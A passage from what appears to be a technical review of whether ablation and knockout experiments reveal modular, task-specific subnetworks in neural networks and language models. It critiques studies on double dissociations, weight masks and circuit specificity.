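| 50 random | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.51–0.62 |
| 500 random | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18–0.30 |
| 325 previous-token | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.07 |
| 466 induction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.03 |
| 537–622 in-context learning | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |

The skill paths matter more than random ones, since removing 325 previous-token paths did more damage than removing 500 random paths. But the results don't show one-way harm between skills, because removing any skill's paths destroyed every skill, including the previous-token skill, which shouldn't need the connections that only induction uses.

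This doesn't refute the hierarchy, because the experiment couldn't have revealed it. If induction includes the previous-token skill, the set of induction paths should contain previous-token paths, so removing the whole set should harm both skills. The scores are also at the floor, so a larger effect would look the same as a smaller one.

The pruned graph is fragile to begin with, since removing just 50 random paths changes about half of the answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), describes a search that deletes every connection it can without changing the top token. That would leave few dispensable connections, which may explain the fragility. The published version describes pruning with ACDC instead but reports identical removal results, so it isn't clear which procedure produced them.

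The evidence for nesting comes mainly from overlap. Chen and colleagues find that 74% of the connections in the induction paths also belong to the previous-token paths, compared with 19% for ordinary ACDC circuits. However, nesting predicts a high share in the other direction, with most previous-token connections reappearing in the induction paths.

A better test would be to cut a few connections at a time, chosen from those that only induction uses. This should impair induction but not the previous-token skill. It should also largely spare the task of completing a span of years, whose paths share 68% of their connections with the previous-token skill but only 13% with induction.

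### Can a double dissociation arise without modules?

Two tasks can use exactly the same connections and still show a double dissociation. Suppose A and B both need every connection in two groups, M₁ and M₂, but A relies more on M₁ and B more on M₂. A cut in M₁ might lower A's score by 20 points and B's by 5, and a cut in M₂ might do the reverse. Each bracket of the contrast is then 15, although no connection belongs to one task alone. Removing all of M₁ would make both tasks fail, which would show that both depend on it.

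There may not even be distinct groups. Shallice gives the example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see where the other can't, but the brain has no separate module for each location.

David Plaut made the best-known case against the inference in 1995, using a network that turned written words into meanings and then into pronunciations. Davies reports that all its connections processed both concrete and abstract words. Removing 20% of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words but largely spared its reading of concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to a set of "clean-up" units impaired its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones.

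The pathway from the letters produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and the clean-up loop refined it. Concrete words had more semantic features for the loop to use. The difference in how the words used the two pathways was enough to produce the double dissociation. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* reports double dissociations in a simpler network with only two sets of units.

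Bullinaria accepts Plaut's results but thinks the disagreement is largely about what "module" means. The two pathways do different jobs, and each kind of word depends on them to a different degree. The pathways might count as modules if a module only has to make a distinct contribution. If removing a module must do little harm to other skills, whether they count depends on how much performance on the other tasks drops, which the label "double dissociation" doesn't specify.

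Network size also matters. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each. Bullinaria divided each unit's contribution to an output by the sum of all the contributions. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the sum, because contributions of opposite sign cancelled out. Removing one could change the output drastically, in either direction. With 100 hidden units, few contributions were that large, and in larger networks the apparent double dissociations disappeared. An isolated circuit of a few dozen connections may have the same weakness, which is another reason to repeat its cuts in the full model.

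Bullinaria and Chater argued in 1995 that fully distributed networks, in which each unit contributes only a little, produce only single dissociations. Bullinaria later found an exception by presenting irregular patterns about 30 times as often as regular ones, so that frequency offset the advantage of regularity. Bullinaria produced a cross-over by varying the amount of damage and by removing hidden units in some tests and connections in others. The two cuts in a comparison should therefore remove the same number of the same kind of component.

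Chance may also explain why one task falls further than another. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations can be the two tails of a bell curve of results from a single mechanism. Plunkett and Bandelow tested this in 2006 with a network that produced plurals and past tenses. They made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 copies, performance on regular verbs stayed at or above 95% of its original level while performance on irregular verbs fell to half or less, and one copy showed the reverse.

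If a researcher picks two copies at random, the chance that they form this double dissociation is

2 · (126/13,720) · (1/13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million.

But a researcher who searches all the copies for the most selective pair will find one. The same could happen when someone cuts each of the 2,041 connections in the coarse graph of GPT-2 small and reports only the most selective cut in each direction. Testing those two cuts on fresh prompts wouldn't solve the problem, because each cut may really hurt one task more than the other. It is safer to choose the connections using only their own task and then report the drops for all of them.

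Davies replies that these examples refute only a rule that nobody needs, namely that a double dissociation proves the existence of modules. Like other scientific evidence, it can still make one explanation more probable than another. If T₂ is the theory that the tasks use separate mechanisms, T₁ the theory that they share one, and DD the double dissociation, Bayes' theorem gives

P(T₂|DD) / P(T₁|DD) = [P(DD|T₂) / P(DD|T₁)] · [P(T₂) / P(T₁)].

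Suppose that random pairs of damaged networks would show the pattern 100 times in a million if the mechanisms were separate. That is about 77 times the rate for Plunkett and Bandelow's network, which is 1.3 in a million. If the odds had been 10 to 1 against separate mechanisms, seeing the pattern would change them to almost 8 to 1 in favour. The 100 is invented. To measure the real rate, Davies suggests damaging a network with one route trained only on regular verbs and another trained only on irregular ones.

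Counting how many cuts cause each selective loss is more informative than presenting one example of each. Plunkett and Bandelow's single mechanism produced one loss 126 times as often as the other, and they would expect a more even balance from two routes.

Researchers who cut connections have some advantages over those who study patients, because they know exactly what they removed, can restore it, and can repeat the experiment on the same network. Davies argues that evidence of separate damage sites can strengthen the case for separate mechanisms. Neuropsychologists have to assume that an injury removes functions without causing the rest of the brain to reorganise. A model's weights don't change after a cut, although its backup heads may compensate.

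### When the search itself creates the selectivity

A subnetwork can also be selective because researchers trained it to be. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for weights in GPT-2 models whose removal would erase a small group of facts, such as "A district is a region", and leave other facts intact. They trained an on/off mask over the weights in the upper half of the model to minimise

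L = λ₁L_suppress + λ₂L_facts + λ₃L_text + λ₄L_sparse.

The first three terms apply to the model left after the removal. The first is small when the model's predictions for the target facts are close to uniform over the vocabulary. The next two are small when its predictions for other facts and for ordinary text stay close to the original model's. The last limits the number of weights in the removed subnetwork.

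The results for GPT-2 small on seven groups of facts look highly specific. The table shows the average change in perplexity, with the intact model's perplexity in the column headings:

| Weights removed | Target facts (162) | Other facts (73) | Ordinary text (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subnetwork | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights, same number | +24 | +15 | +2 |

The scores for other facts and text come from examples outside the training set, so the mask's protection extends beyond the examples used to train it. But the search was explicitly designed to harm one group and protect the other, and the table shows that it did both. Bayazit and colleagues also chose among saved versions of each mask by requiring perplexity to rise by at least a set amount on the target facts and by no more than set amounts on the rest.

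They tested the role of the term that protects other facts by leaving it out. In a comparison on three groups of facts, the full method raised perplexity by 378 on the target facts and 1.6 on other facts. Without the term, the increases were 21,141 and 1,698. Perplexity still rose more on the target facts, but the other facts were no longer nearly unaffected.

Like the IOI sheaves, these subnetworks are not unique. They contain 1.4% of the weights the mask could remove, which is still about 600,000 weights for groups of 11 to 19 facts. Searches with different random starting points found subnetworks that shared only 3–4% of their weights. Removing the weights common to three searches raised perplexity on the target facts by only 8, while removing every weight found by any of the three raised it by 1,984. So the weights a search selects are not necessarily where the model stores the facts.

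Some further tests support a degree of specificity. The target facts remained hard for the model in 20 other phrasings, while other facts were mostly unaffected. Bayazit and colleagues also removed a subnetwork for facts needed to answer 363 commonsense questions, then trained a new answer layer. Accuracy on those questions was 22.8%, compared with 37.2% when they trained the same layer on the intact model. Since chance is 20% with five choices per question, the model lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 9% on a general set of development questions. When they also adjusted the rest of the model, the loss on the 363 questions was only about 4 points.

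They then split the 363 questions in two and trained a mask for one half. On average, accuracy was 3.6 points lower on the targeted half than on the other. This comparison is more demanding because both halves contain the same kind of question. The difference is much smaller than one might expect from the table of perplexities.

To test for modularity, researchers need to measure skills that played no part in training the mask or choosing its final version. New examples of the protected facts aren't enough, because the mask was trained to spare that category. If researchers claim that skills A and B are separate, they should search for each skill's subnetwork without using the other skill's prompts. Otherwise, a double dissociation could appear simply because each mask was trained to harm one skill and protect the other.

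A useful control would be to assign facts to the target and protected groups at random and train a new mask. If the new mask separates these random groups as cleanly as the original mask separates meaningful ones, the selectivity reflects the flexibility of the search rather than how the model organises its knowledge.

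## Does the test give the right answer when the structure is known?

The result of a knockout is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows in advance how the model's skills are arranged. Researchers have therefore tried the method on small networks and on tasks they designed themselves. This is only a partial check, because the designers know which operations a task requires, but training determines how the network carries them out. If the test finds that a network isn't modular, the network may really have mixed the operations together. The right answer is certain only when researchers set the connections by hand. Most of these experiments also remove whole sets of weights, so they test the logic of comparing tasks more than the effect of cutting single connections.

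### Two sums, or a sum and a product

Csordás and colleagues gave the weight-mask approach its first full statement. To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. To test for reuse, they used the double-addition task described earlier, in which two sums have separate inputs and outputs. They then froze each network, learned a mask for each operation, and removed all the weights in one mask at a time. The intact networks were almost always right, and the table shows average accuracy after each removal:

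| Network and task | Weights removed | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, two sums | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| | Second sum | 92% | 21% |
| Feedforward, addition and multiplication | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| | Multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| Recurrent, addition and multiplication | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| | Multiplication | 1% | 2% |

Removing weights produced a clear double dissociation between the two sums, which are the same operation, but not between addition and multiplication. In the feedforward network, removing multiplication's weights ruined both operations. This was also a larger removal, because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. In the recurrent network, removing either operation's weights destroyed both. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the amount of sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how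 similar the operations are.

Keeping only each mask's weights, by contrast, made the two operations look completely separate. Each subnetwork scored 100% on its own operation and at most 3% on the other. Both results make sense if the operations share some weights. Suppose addition depends on weight sets P and S, and multiplication depends on Q and S. If only P and S are kept, multiplication fails because Q is missing. If P and S are removed, both operations fail because S is missing. Only removing P by itself would harm addition and spare multiplication.

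Csordás and colleagues removed exclusive weights of this kind from networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They trained a mask on nine classes so that it would remove weights needed only for the tenth. In one such network, accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40–60%, depending on the class, while accuracy on the others fell little. The network then misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. However, because the mask was trained without examples of the tenth class, training did not favor keeping weights that raised that class's score and somewhat favored discarding them. Part of the selectivity may therefore come from how the mask was trained.

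### Checks on the masks

Csordás and colleagues ran one experiment with a known answer. In the double-addition network, they copied the input and output weights of one sum onto the other, which made the two sums indistinguishable in the hidden layers (those between input and output). The masks for the two sums should then overlap in those layers, and they did, almost perfectly. The method can therefore detect sharing when it exists, but this experiment measured the overlap between masks, not the loss of accuracy after a knockout.

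Csordás and colleagues also checked whether the separate inputs and outputs could explain the result. Removing the first sum's weights also removes its input and output weights, which would harm that sum alone even if the hidden layers were entirely shared. They therefore repeated the knockout in the hidden layers only, and in the first and last layers kept the weights that a mask for the whole task had selected. After losing the first sum's hidden weights, the feedforward network scored 7% on the first sum and 62% on the second. After losing the second sum's hidden weights, it scored 63% on the first and 8% on the second. The separation therefore extended to the hidden layers, although the score on the other sum dropped more than before.

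Leaving the first and last layers completely intact changed the result. With the same hidden weights removed, accuracy was around 90% on both sums, including the one whose weights were missing. The network apparently contained other subnetworks that could do the sum, but they relied on input and output weights that the masks had discarded. A researcher who saw only this version would conclude that the first sum had no module, while the earlier version, which also disabled these backup subnetworks, would suggest that it had one.

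The result also depends on how strongly the mask search penalizes keeping weights. Too weak a penalty leaves unneeded weights in the masks, so the two tasks appear to share more than they do, while too strong a penalty removes essential weights. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty by learning a mask for the full task, raising the penalty until performance began to fall, and then lowering it slightly. Network size also affects the result, because networks that are too small for their task share more weights. With suitable settings, the masks can be stable. Two masks for the same pair of image classes overlapped by 93% on average.

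### Why reuse was rare

Csordás and colleagues found little reuse in their networks. Besides learning addition twice, the networks failed to share weights between digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. A new first layer would have been enough to unscramble each version, but successive tasks shared less than 20% of their weights until the network ran out of free ones. When the researchers set the masks to favor weights already in use, the later layers shared much more, so reuse was possible but ordinary training didn't produce it.

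They found something similar in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. A mask learned from some of the commands discarded weights that the network needed for others, although the same rules governed all of them. Their explanation is that a network has to bring data from different places to a shared module in the same form, which is hard to learn because the weights that move the data also transform it.

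Test examples for a knockout are harder to choose if a network handles "jump twice" and "walk twice" with partly different weights. No single subnetwork then handles "twice", so the own-task drop will depend on which commands the researcher tests.

### Rules made of two parts

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) found more evidence of modularity, using tasks that require two judgements at once. The networks had to pick the odd one out of four images or four sentences. In one task, three images showed a shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network can solve this task with separate detectors for "inside" and "contact", or by learning the combination as a single pattern.

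Lepori and colleagues learned a weight mask for each detector and removed all the weights it selected together. They then used two sets of test images, one where the odd image broke only the "inside" part of the rule and one where it broke only the "contact" part. If the detectors are modular, removing the weights for "inside" should lower accuracy more on the first set than on the second. For sentences, the two parts were the grammatical number of two words that have to agree, such as a subject and its verb.

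Lepori and colleagues report statistics for 16 combinations of network, task and detector. When they kept only a detector's weights, the network did significantly better on that detector's own test than on the other test in all 16. When they removed those weights, scores on the two tests differed significantly in only 8. As with addition and multiplication, keeping a subnetwork made the skills look more separate than removing it did. In ResNet50, an image network, the detector for the number of shapes was separable when the task paired it with "inside" but not with "contact". They suggest that in the second case the number detector was spread widely across the network, while "contact" was kept in a small module.

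They also ran the procedure on networks with random, untrained weights. These networks have learned neither detector, so any selectivity found in them comes from the mask search. Three sets of results from the trained networks, including those for the number detector in the contact task, did not differ significantly from the random networks' results. The other results did differ, which makes them the strongest evidence in the study.

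For each detector, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of search settings. Among the masks that reached 90% accuracy, they chose the one whose removal produced the largest gap between the two tests. They chose it using separate validation examples, so the final scores are fair for the chosen masks, but they describe the most selective mask the search could produce rather than a typical one. The comparison with random networks corrects for this only if the random networks went through the same selection.

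Some of the non-significant results may be misses. The study covers only three trained networks of each architecture per dataset, and other routes may have compensated for the removed weights. Lepori and colleagues trained without dropout because it makes networks more resistant to knockouts. The test might therefore miss modules in a network trained with dropout.

### Pruning a network until its structure shows

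Another approach is to make a network's wiring match its task and then look for the parts. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, started with a logical function whose first two outputs depend only on its first two inputs, and whose last two depend only on its last two. They measured an input's influence on an output by multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path between them and adding up the products. The relevant paths were clearly stronger than the irrelevant ones in networks with one hidden layer, but not in any of the six networks with two or three hidden layers, although every network computed the function perfectly.

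The irrelevant paths in the deeper networks must either cancel out or have too little effect to change the answer. If they cancel out, cutting just one could harm an output that doesn't depend on that path's input. A knockout would then suggest that the two halves share a mechanism, even though the paths together contribute nothing to the answer.

Patil and colleagues pruned networks to expose their structure, removing the least important neurons and then the smallest individual weights. They retrained the network after each round and stopped when it could no longer match its original accuracy. For a task with two handwritten digits side by side, pruning produced two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. The method did worse when the network had fewer layers than the task had levels, when two sub-functions shared many inputs, and when few later steps used a sub-function's result.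 In a more complex digit task, it usually failed to divide the middle layers.

These experiments show that a network can adopt modular wiring, but not that the original network already had it. The retraining may have created the separation, and the same concern applies to Circuit Condensation.

### Disabling modules in a navigating agent

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, encouraged modularity during training and then tested it with knockouts. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to reach a target on a small grid. They gave each neuron a position and added the penalty

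λ · Σ log((d − 0.95)·|w| + 1),

where w is a weight and d is the distance between the neurons it joins, from 1 for neighbours directly across a layer to about 1.41 for the most distant pairs. For small weights, the longest links cost about nine times as much as the shortest. The training program also moved neurons around within their layers to shorten important links. An algorithm then grouped the neurons into modules according to the weights between them and the correlations in their activity.

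In the task of walking to one of two keys, the algorithm found one module for vertical moves and one for horizontal moves. Soligo and colleagues disabled a whole module by setting all its parameters to −50. The table compares a network trained with a weak penalty and one trained with a penalty six times as strong:

| Penalty | Module disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
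| Weak | None | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| | Up/down | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| | Left/right | 72% | 28% | 16% |
| Strong | None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| | Up/down | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| | Left/right | 97% | 3% | 39% |

In the weakly penalised network, the reported reductions were 91% for up/down moves and 42% for left/right moves, although the listed frequencies imply about 44% for left/right moves. Under the strong penalty, both reductions were about 95%, so the modules looked cleaner.

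These percentages are a poor measure of the off-task drop. The two kinds of move always add up to 100%, so when one becomes rarer the other becomes more common, whether or not the agent still chooses it well. The success rate is also a poor measure, because reaching a key usually takes moves along both axes. In the weakly penalised network, disabling the left/right module had the smaller effect on the moves but lowered the success rate more. A better measure would be how often the agent still moves in the correct direction along the axis whose module was left intact.

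A three-dimensional version of the task gives some evidence of interference. Disabling the up/down module cut the share of up/down moves from 21% to 6%, but it also cut left/right moves from 43% to 23%, while forward/backward moves rose from 36% to 71%. By contrast, disabling the left/right module barely changed the share of up/down moves.

Another doubt is that setting the modules' parameters to −50 may directly lower the scores of the moves, whatever the rest of the module was computing, because the modules extend to the outputs that choose those moves. Setting the parameters to zero, and disabling random groups of the same size for comparison, would help to show whether the effect comes from the replacement value or from the loss of the module's computation. The same training produced only one module for the video game Pong, where the agent moves along one axis, which is reassuring.

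### When the extraction guarantees the result

Single cuts play a larger part in Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. Their main network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons and computes five rules for two numbers a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The network writes each answer in binary on its own block of seven outputs. In October 2026 the researchers reported setting each of the 194,700 weights to zero, one at a time, and scoring its importance to rule r as

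S = E‖f_r(x) − f_r⁽⁻ᵠ⁾(x)‖²,

the average squared change in that rule's outputs when weight q is missing. For each rule, they kept at most the top quarter of the weights in each layer and set all others to zero. The single cuts thus selected the subnetwork, but the test of the subnetwork was whether it could work alone. Shi and colleagues did not remove it from the full network.

Each rule's subnetwork was tested on every rule and scored highest on its own. In a related experiment, one rule counted five times as much as the others during training. The measure was how far a subnetwork's accuracy on its own rule exceeded its average on the other four, relative to the full network. This margin was about 0.16–0.19 when the favoured rule was ab or a(a + b), and much smaller when it was a² or b². Accuracy is the share of binary digits that are correct, so guessing scores about half, and even perfect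 separation would give a margin well below 1.

The way the researchers selected output weights makes the pattern in the matrix nearly inevitable. An output weight for multiplication can't affect the outputs for addition, so its importance to addition is exactly zero and the search discards it. The addition subnetwork then gives the same answer to every multiplication problem. This would happen even if the hidden layers used the same weights for both rules, so the matrix would show five specialised subnetworks even in a network that had none.

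The study's controls don't address this problem because they all keep the same rule for choosing output weights. They include training without a penalty or with a different one, estimating importance from gradients instead of cutting each connection, two other families of tasks, and a small transformer. A better control would leave the output layer intact and select only within the hidden layers, as Csordás and colleagues did in one of their checks. Testing random subnetworks of the same size would also show how much accuracy remains without selection by importance.

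The subnetworks can still be reused, however. Shi and colleagues fed the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork to calculate a(a + b), without retraining. With the stronger penalties, this chain did at least as well as the full network. But the researchers connected the two subnetworks themselves, so the result doesn't show that the full network reuses them.

### How much does training for sparsity contribute?

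A separate measure in the same study avoids the output layer and shows how the penalty changes the effects of single weights. For each important weight in a hidden layer, Shi and colleagues calculated the share p_r of its total importance that belongs to each of the five rules, and then

z = (Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight's score, z, is 0 if the weight matters equally to all five rules and 1 if it matters to only one. If its shares across the five rules are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, z is (0.66 − 0.2)/0.8 ≈ 0.58. The layer's score is the average of z, with more important weights counting for more.

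Training without a penalty gave a median score of 0.28 in the deepest hidden layer. A weak penalty on the size of the weights raised the score to 0.48, and one five times as strong raised it to 0.88. Doubling the stronger penalty gave a score of 0.87. The first layer remained much less specialised. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero, produced less specialisation in the deeper layers than an equally strong penalty on their absolute size.

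The scores probably overstate specialisation, because a weight's effect on a rule counts only if it is in the top quarter of effects on that rule. In the example, if the weight's effect ranks that high only for the first rule, the weight's z becomes 1. But the cutoff was the same at every penalty strength, so it is unlikely to explain the increase from 0.28 to 0.88.

Penalties can also reduce performance. In Soligo and colleagues' two tasks with moving obstacles, success rates were 11–13% lower by the time separate modules appeared, compared with 0.8% lower in the key task.

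Skills can be separable without sparsity training, since neither the double-addition networks nor those of Lepori and colleagues had a sparsity penalty on their own weights. But sparsity training does seem to make the separation much sharper. Knockouts should therefore produce more mixed results in networks trained without such a penalty, including most language models, than in networks trained to be sparse.

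## Are the subnetworks of language models specific to their tasks?

Knockout experiments on language models give mixed results. Removing a circuit made of whole heads and MLP blocks often damages unrelated tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, while removing a few heads or a small set of neurons can be far more selective. The most direct test would cut the connections in one skill's circuit one at a time and measure several skills after each cut. Most of the cross-task evidence instead comes from removing anything from five heads to several thousand neurons at once, or from keeping one circuit and replacing every connection outside it.

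### Running one task's circuit on another task

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used EAP-IG, which they had developed earlier, to compare connections across ten tasks. They extracted circuits from five models with two to eight billion weights. Five of the tasks were formal, which means they concerned grammar, word forms or word categories (for example, making a verb agree with its subject). The other five were functional and required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation, as IOI does. Some neuroscientists think the human brain handles the two kinds of task in separate regions.

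Each circuit consisted of the smallest number of top-ranked connections that recovered at least 85% of the full model's performance. Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks, replacing the signals on all connections outside it with those from corrupted prompts. They scored the result with the usual faithfulness formula and call this score cross-task faithfulness. A score of 0.11 means that task A's circuit closes 11% of the performance gap on task B between the fully corrupted model and the intact one.

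The median score was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks. When the circuit and the task were of different kinds, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A clustering algorithm that used only these scores grouped all the formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones. The grouping was clearer when the researchers repeated the experiment with circuits made of whole parts or neurons.

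These scores show that a circuit is rarely enough to perform another task, even a related one, but not how removing the circuit's connections from the model would affect that other task. A subnetwork can fail at a second task when it runs alone and still contain parts that the second task needs, as with Csordás and colleagues' addition and multiplication networks.

Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, and that most of the connections common to all the circuits ran from one MLP block to another, at every depth. They also added an arithmetic task written in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens. The circuits for these still overlapped slightly with those for the formal tasks, so the sharing did not arise merely because every task involved reading sentences.

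### Removing heads and MLP blocks, or neurons

Li and Subramani tested specificity by knockout in five models with two to four billion weights each. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors), and easy and hard school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

They scored every unit in the model on each of 1,000 prompts. A task's circuit consists of the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. The units were attention heads and MLP blocks in one version and individual MLP neurons in the other. They scored the units in both versions with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). RelP uses a similar product but changes how the importance signal passes backwards through the network, so that its total stays the same from layer to layer.

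They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. If Δ(A, B) is the drop on task A after the removal of task B's circuit, the specificity gap for A is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − (1/5) · Σ Δ(A, B),

where the sum runs over the five other tasks B. Suppose that removing addition's own circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and that removing the other circuits lowers it by 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The average of those five is 30, so the gap is 30 points. A gap of zero means that addition suffers no more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's.

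The table gives the average gap over the six tasks, in points of accuracy, when the replacement value was zero:

| Model | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
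| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When the replacement values were means instead of zeros, the averages were 1.6, 6.9, 36.1 and 30.7, so the contrast between whole parts and neurons doesn't depend on zeroing.

The gap of 0.7 points is weaker evidence against modularity than it seems, because EAP-IG ranked MLP blocks near the top for every task. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a typical circuit contained more than 20 of them and few or no attention heads. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B included all 28 of its MLP blocks. Removing nearly every MLP block should ruin almost any task, and circuits that each contain most of the blocks can hardly differ between tasks. In the Gemma models, the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical.

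RelP chose fewer MLP blocks, and its gaps were larger in the two Gemma models but close to zero in the other three. Its circuits were also less important to their own tasks. Their average necessity, which compares the damage with that from a random set of the same size and type, was 0.11, while EAP-IG's was 0.56. A circuit that barely matters more to its own task than a random set does can't show much specificity.

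The neuron results are more clearly selective, but removing one task's neurons also impaired the others. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own EAP-IG neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55–72% of accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Removing another task's neurons still eliminated 26–31% of accuracy on these four tasks, which is a sizeable drop for subnetworks that are supposed to be functionally modular.

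Circuit size also affects the comparison. In the same model, the ARC Challenge circuit had about 170 neurons and the CopyColors circuit about 6,900. Ablating a larger circuit is likely to damage every task more, which tends to raise the gap for its own task and lower the gaps for the others. Ablating random sets of neurons matched to each circuit's size would show how much of the off-task damage comes from size alone.

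### What the circuits share

Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one circuit. They included only the heads and MLP blocks that appeared in the circuits of all 1,000 prompts. Removing the shared parts caused the largest drop on every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to one task generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. On addition, however, removing the exclusive parts eliminated 95% of accuracy, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks.

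In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the prompt contains. Another attends to the words that matter for the task, directing 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in IOI. Its function seems to be general, though the information it collects varies by task. Removing such a head would harm several skills, but a single connection leaving it might serve only one of them.

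The task's EAP-IG circuit contained a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks in an individual prompt's circuit, but only 3.9% of the neurons. The neurons that a researcher removes as "the addition circuit" therefore include only a small fraction of those that score highly on a given sum.

Li and Subramani also tested the features of a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal signal as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits but only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

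### Neurons for four domains

Han and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about modularity, using larger models and broader task categories. They assigned 46 tasks to four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that most supported the right answer, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model. They then ran each of the other 45 tasks with those neurons set to their values on an alternative prompt with a different answer. They did not test the neurons on the task used to select them, because they considered a drop in performance there inevitable.

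Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks from other domains, a ratio of 10.3. The table gives the averages by domain:

| Domain of the removed neurons | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | < 0.0001 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 44.3 | 0.006 |
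| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.021 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.074 |

The p-values come from a permutation test, in which the researchers shuffled the domain labels among the 46 tasks 10,000 times and counted how often the difference between the two kinds of drop was at least as large as with the real labels. The result for social reasoning was not significant at the usual threshold. It was also not significant (p = 0.146) when the researchers removed the other domains' neurons and measured the drop on social tasks.

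Formal reasoning tasks strongly influence the overall average. The 46 tasks form 580 ordered pairs within domains, and 380 of these pair two formal reasoning tasks. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the within-domain drop from 25.9 to 19.1 points and leaves the cross-domain drop at about 2.4, so the within-domain drop is still about 8 times as large. Some tasks are also nearly identical, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, so part of the within-domain damage reflects a single narrow skill.

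Tasks in the same domain could also look alike because they share vocabulary, since the physical tasks mention materials and the social ones mention feelings. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. The overlap between the neurons it used for different tasks separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on being able to solve the problems, although GPT-2 also differs from the main models in size and training.

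The size of the drops depends heavily on the replacement value. In Qwen2.5-32B, the within-domain drop for formal reasoning was 32.9 points with values from the alternative prompt, 8.0 with means and 6.2 with zeros. Values from the alternative prompt push the model towards a wrong answer, while means and zeros only remove support for the right one. With means and zeros, the drops on other domains were below 1 point, so the selective pattern held for both.

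These experiments support the view that subnetworks are specific to domains rather than to individual tasks. A 32-point loss on a different formal reasoning task is a large off-task drop. A researcher who extracted a subnetwork for addition might therefore conclude that it was not specific if they compared it only with logic or code, but would conclude that it was if they compared it with grammar.

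### Five heads for one capability

Attention heads can be selective too, if researchers remove very few of them. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the five heads that matter most to a capability. Testing heads one at a time takes at least one evaluation for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They instead switched off a different random set of heads in each of 100 to 200 evaluations and fitted the results to

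y = β₀ + Φx + ε.

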